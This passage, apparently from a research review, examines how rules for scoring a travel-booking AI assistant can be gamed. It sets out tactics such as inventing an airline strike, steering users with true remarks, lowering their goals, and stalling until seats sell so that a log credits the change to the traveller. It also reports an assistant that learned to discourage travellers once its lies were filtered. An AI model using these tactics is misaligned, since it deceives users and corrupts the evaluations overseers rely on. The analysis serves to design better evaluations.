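To address the charge of paternalism, Anderson and colleagues propose letting users choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would also give a short reason whenever it pushed back, and the user could overrule it. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. They respond to the objection that follow-ups are noisy and intrusive by arguing that companies already optimize for engagement, which also affects people's lives and which nobody audits. They make this proposal in a position paper and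 have not trained such an assistant.

A follow-up changes the incentive to steer but doesn't necessarily remove it. Suppose that a fraction $r$ of the travellers who switched weekends still prefer the easy one when the company asks, and the others rate the trip a failure. Discouraging the hard weekend then scores

$$0.5 \times 0.9\,r + 0.5 \times 0.3,$$

which is more than 0.30 whenever $r$ is above a third. A delay removes the reward for steering only if at least two thirds of the persuaded travellers change back in time. It should work well against a passing mood, such as the shift in values that Rahman and colleagues found had almost vanished by the next task. But it leaves a reward for persuasion that lasts, and for lies that nobody discovers. A traveller who still believes in the invented strike has little to regret.

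If an assistant is scored on the progress users report toward the goals they hold at the follow-up, it can raise its score by lowering their ambitions, because smaller goals are easier to achieve. Measuring progress against the goals users recorded at the start avoids this, but it brings back the drawbacks of a fixed record.

Anderson and colleagues mention a standard technique for spreading a delayed reward over earlier steps without changing which policy is best. They note that it doesn't help specify the objective. If lasting persuasion raises the score at follow-up, it also raises the spread-out reward. They would also set separate limits on manipulation, but a developer can enforce those only if it can recognize manipulation.

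### What an evaluator can log now

The table compares how the rules treat the two trips.

| Scoring rule | Discouraging a feasible trip | Reporting a sold-out weekend | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final goal | Rewarded | Rewarded | |
| Opening goal only | Penalized | No reward | |
| Opening goal with fallbacks | Penalized | Rewarded | A low value for the fallback, or a cheap search |
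| Predicted rating by the original traveller | Penalized | Rewarded | Availability data from outside the assistant |
| Path-specific objective | No reward | Rewards the booking but not the report | A simulated neutral report |
| Natural-shifts reward | Usually penalized | Rewarded | What travellers would do alone |
| Constrained reward | Forbidden | Usually forbidden | When travellers would have found out |
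| Privileged reward | Penalized | Rewarded | Knowing what an informed traveller wants |
| Unambiguous desirability | Varies | Varies | What "inaction" means |
| The user's own limits on persuasion | Forbidden if they say so | Allowed if they say so | Limits that the assistant hasn't shaped |
| Rating weeks later | Rewarded if persuasion lasts | Rewarded | How many travellers change back |

Most of the useful rules need facts that a final rating leaves out. An evaluator can already record some of them: the opening goal, each revision, who proposed it, and whether the stated reason was true. None of the works this log draws on proposes all of it. τ-bench fixes the goal in advance, and Kim and colleagues' CoTrace tracks who introduced each requirement, but neither checks the assistant's reasons against what its tools returned.

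The log might look like this for four travellers who all began by asking for the hard weekend and ended with another one.

| | Crowds | Invented strike | Sold out | Wedding moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed the change | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant | Traveller |
| Stated reason | The weekend is crowded | The airline is on strike | No seats remain | The sister changed the date |
| Was the reason true? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, according to the traveller |
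| Did seats remain? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Checking the reason catches the strike but not the remarks about crowds, because an assistant can steer a user with true statements. The rule in the last row catches both, but it requires the evaluator to save the search results along with the conversation, or to run the search if the assistant never did.

An evaluator could use the log to score trips, accepting a revised goal only if the traveller proposed it or the original plan had become impossible. Every other trip would be scored against the opening goal. This rule would penalize the discouraged trip and reward the sold-out report. But the assistant would get no credit for a good suggestion that the traveller was glad to accept, such as a quieter weekend with the same concert, unless the opening record listed it as a fallback.

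Training on this score would give the assistant an incentive to manipulate what the log records. It could keep asking for the same dates until the traveller proposed others, and the log would attribute the change to the traveller. It could also ask about meals while the last seats sold, then truthfully report that none remained. Recording timestamps and the assistant's preceding messages would expose some of this. One reason to use the log only for evaluation at first is that the earlier booking assistant learned to discourage travellers once a filter had removed its lies.

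The most useful figure for that purpose is how often the assistant proposes changing a plan that is still possible. Some of those proposals will be good advice, so an evaluator would compare versions of the assistant on the same requests, report the rate for each kind of user, and read a sample of the conversations.
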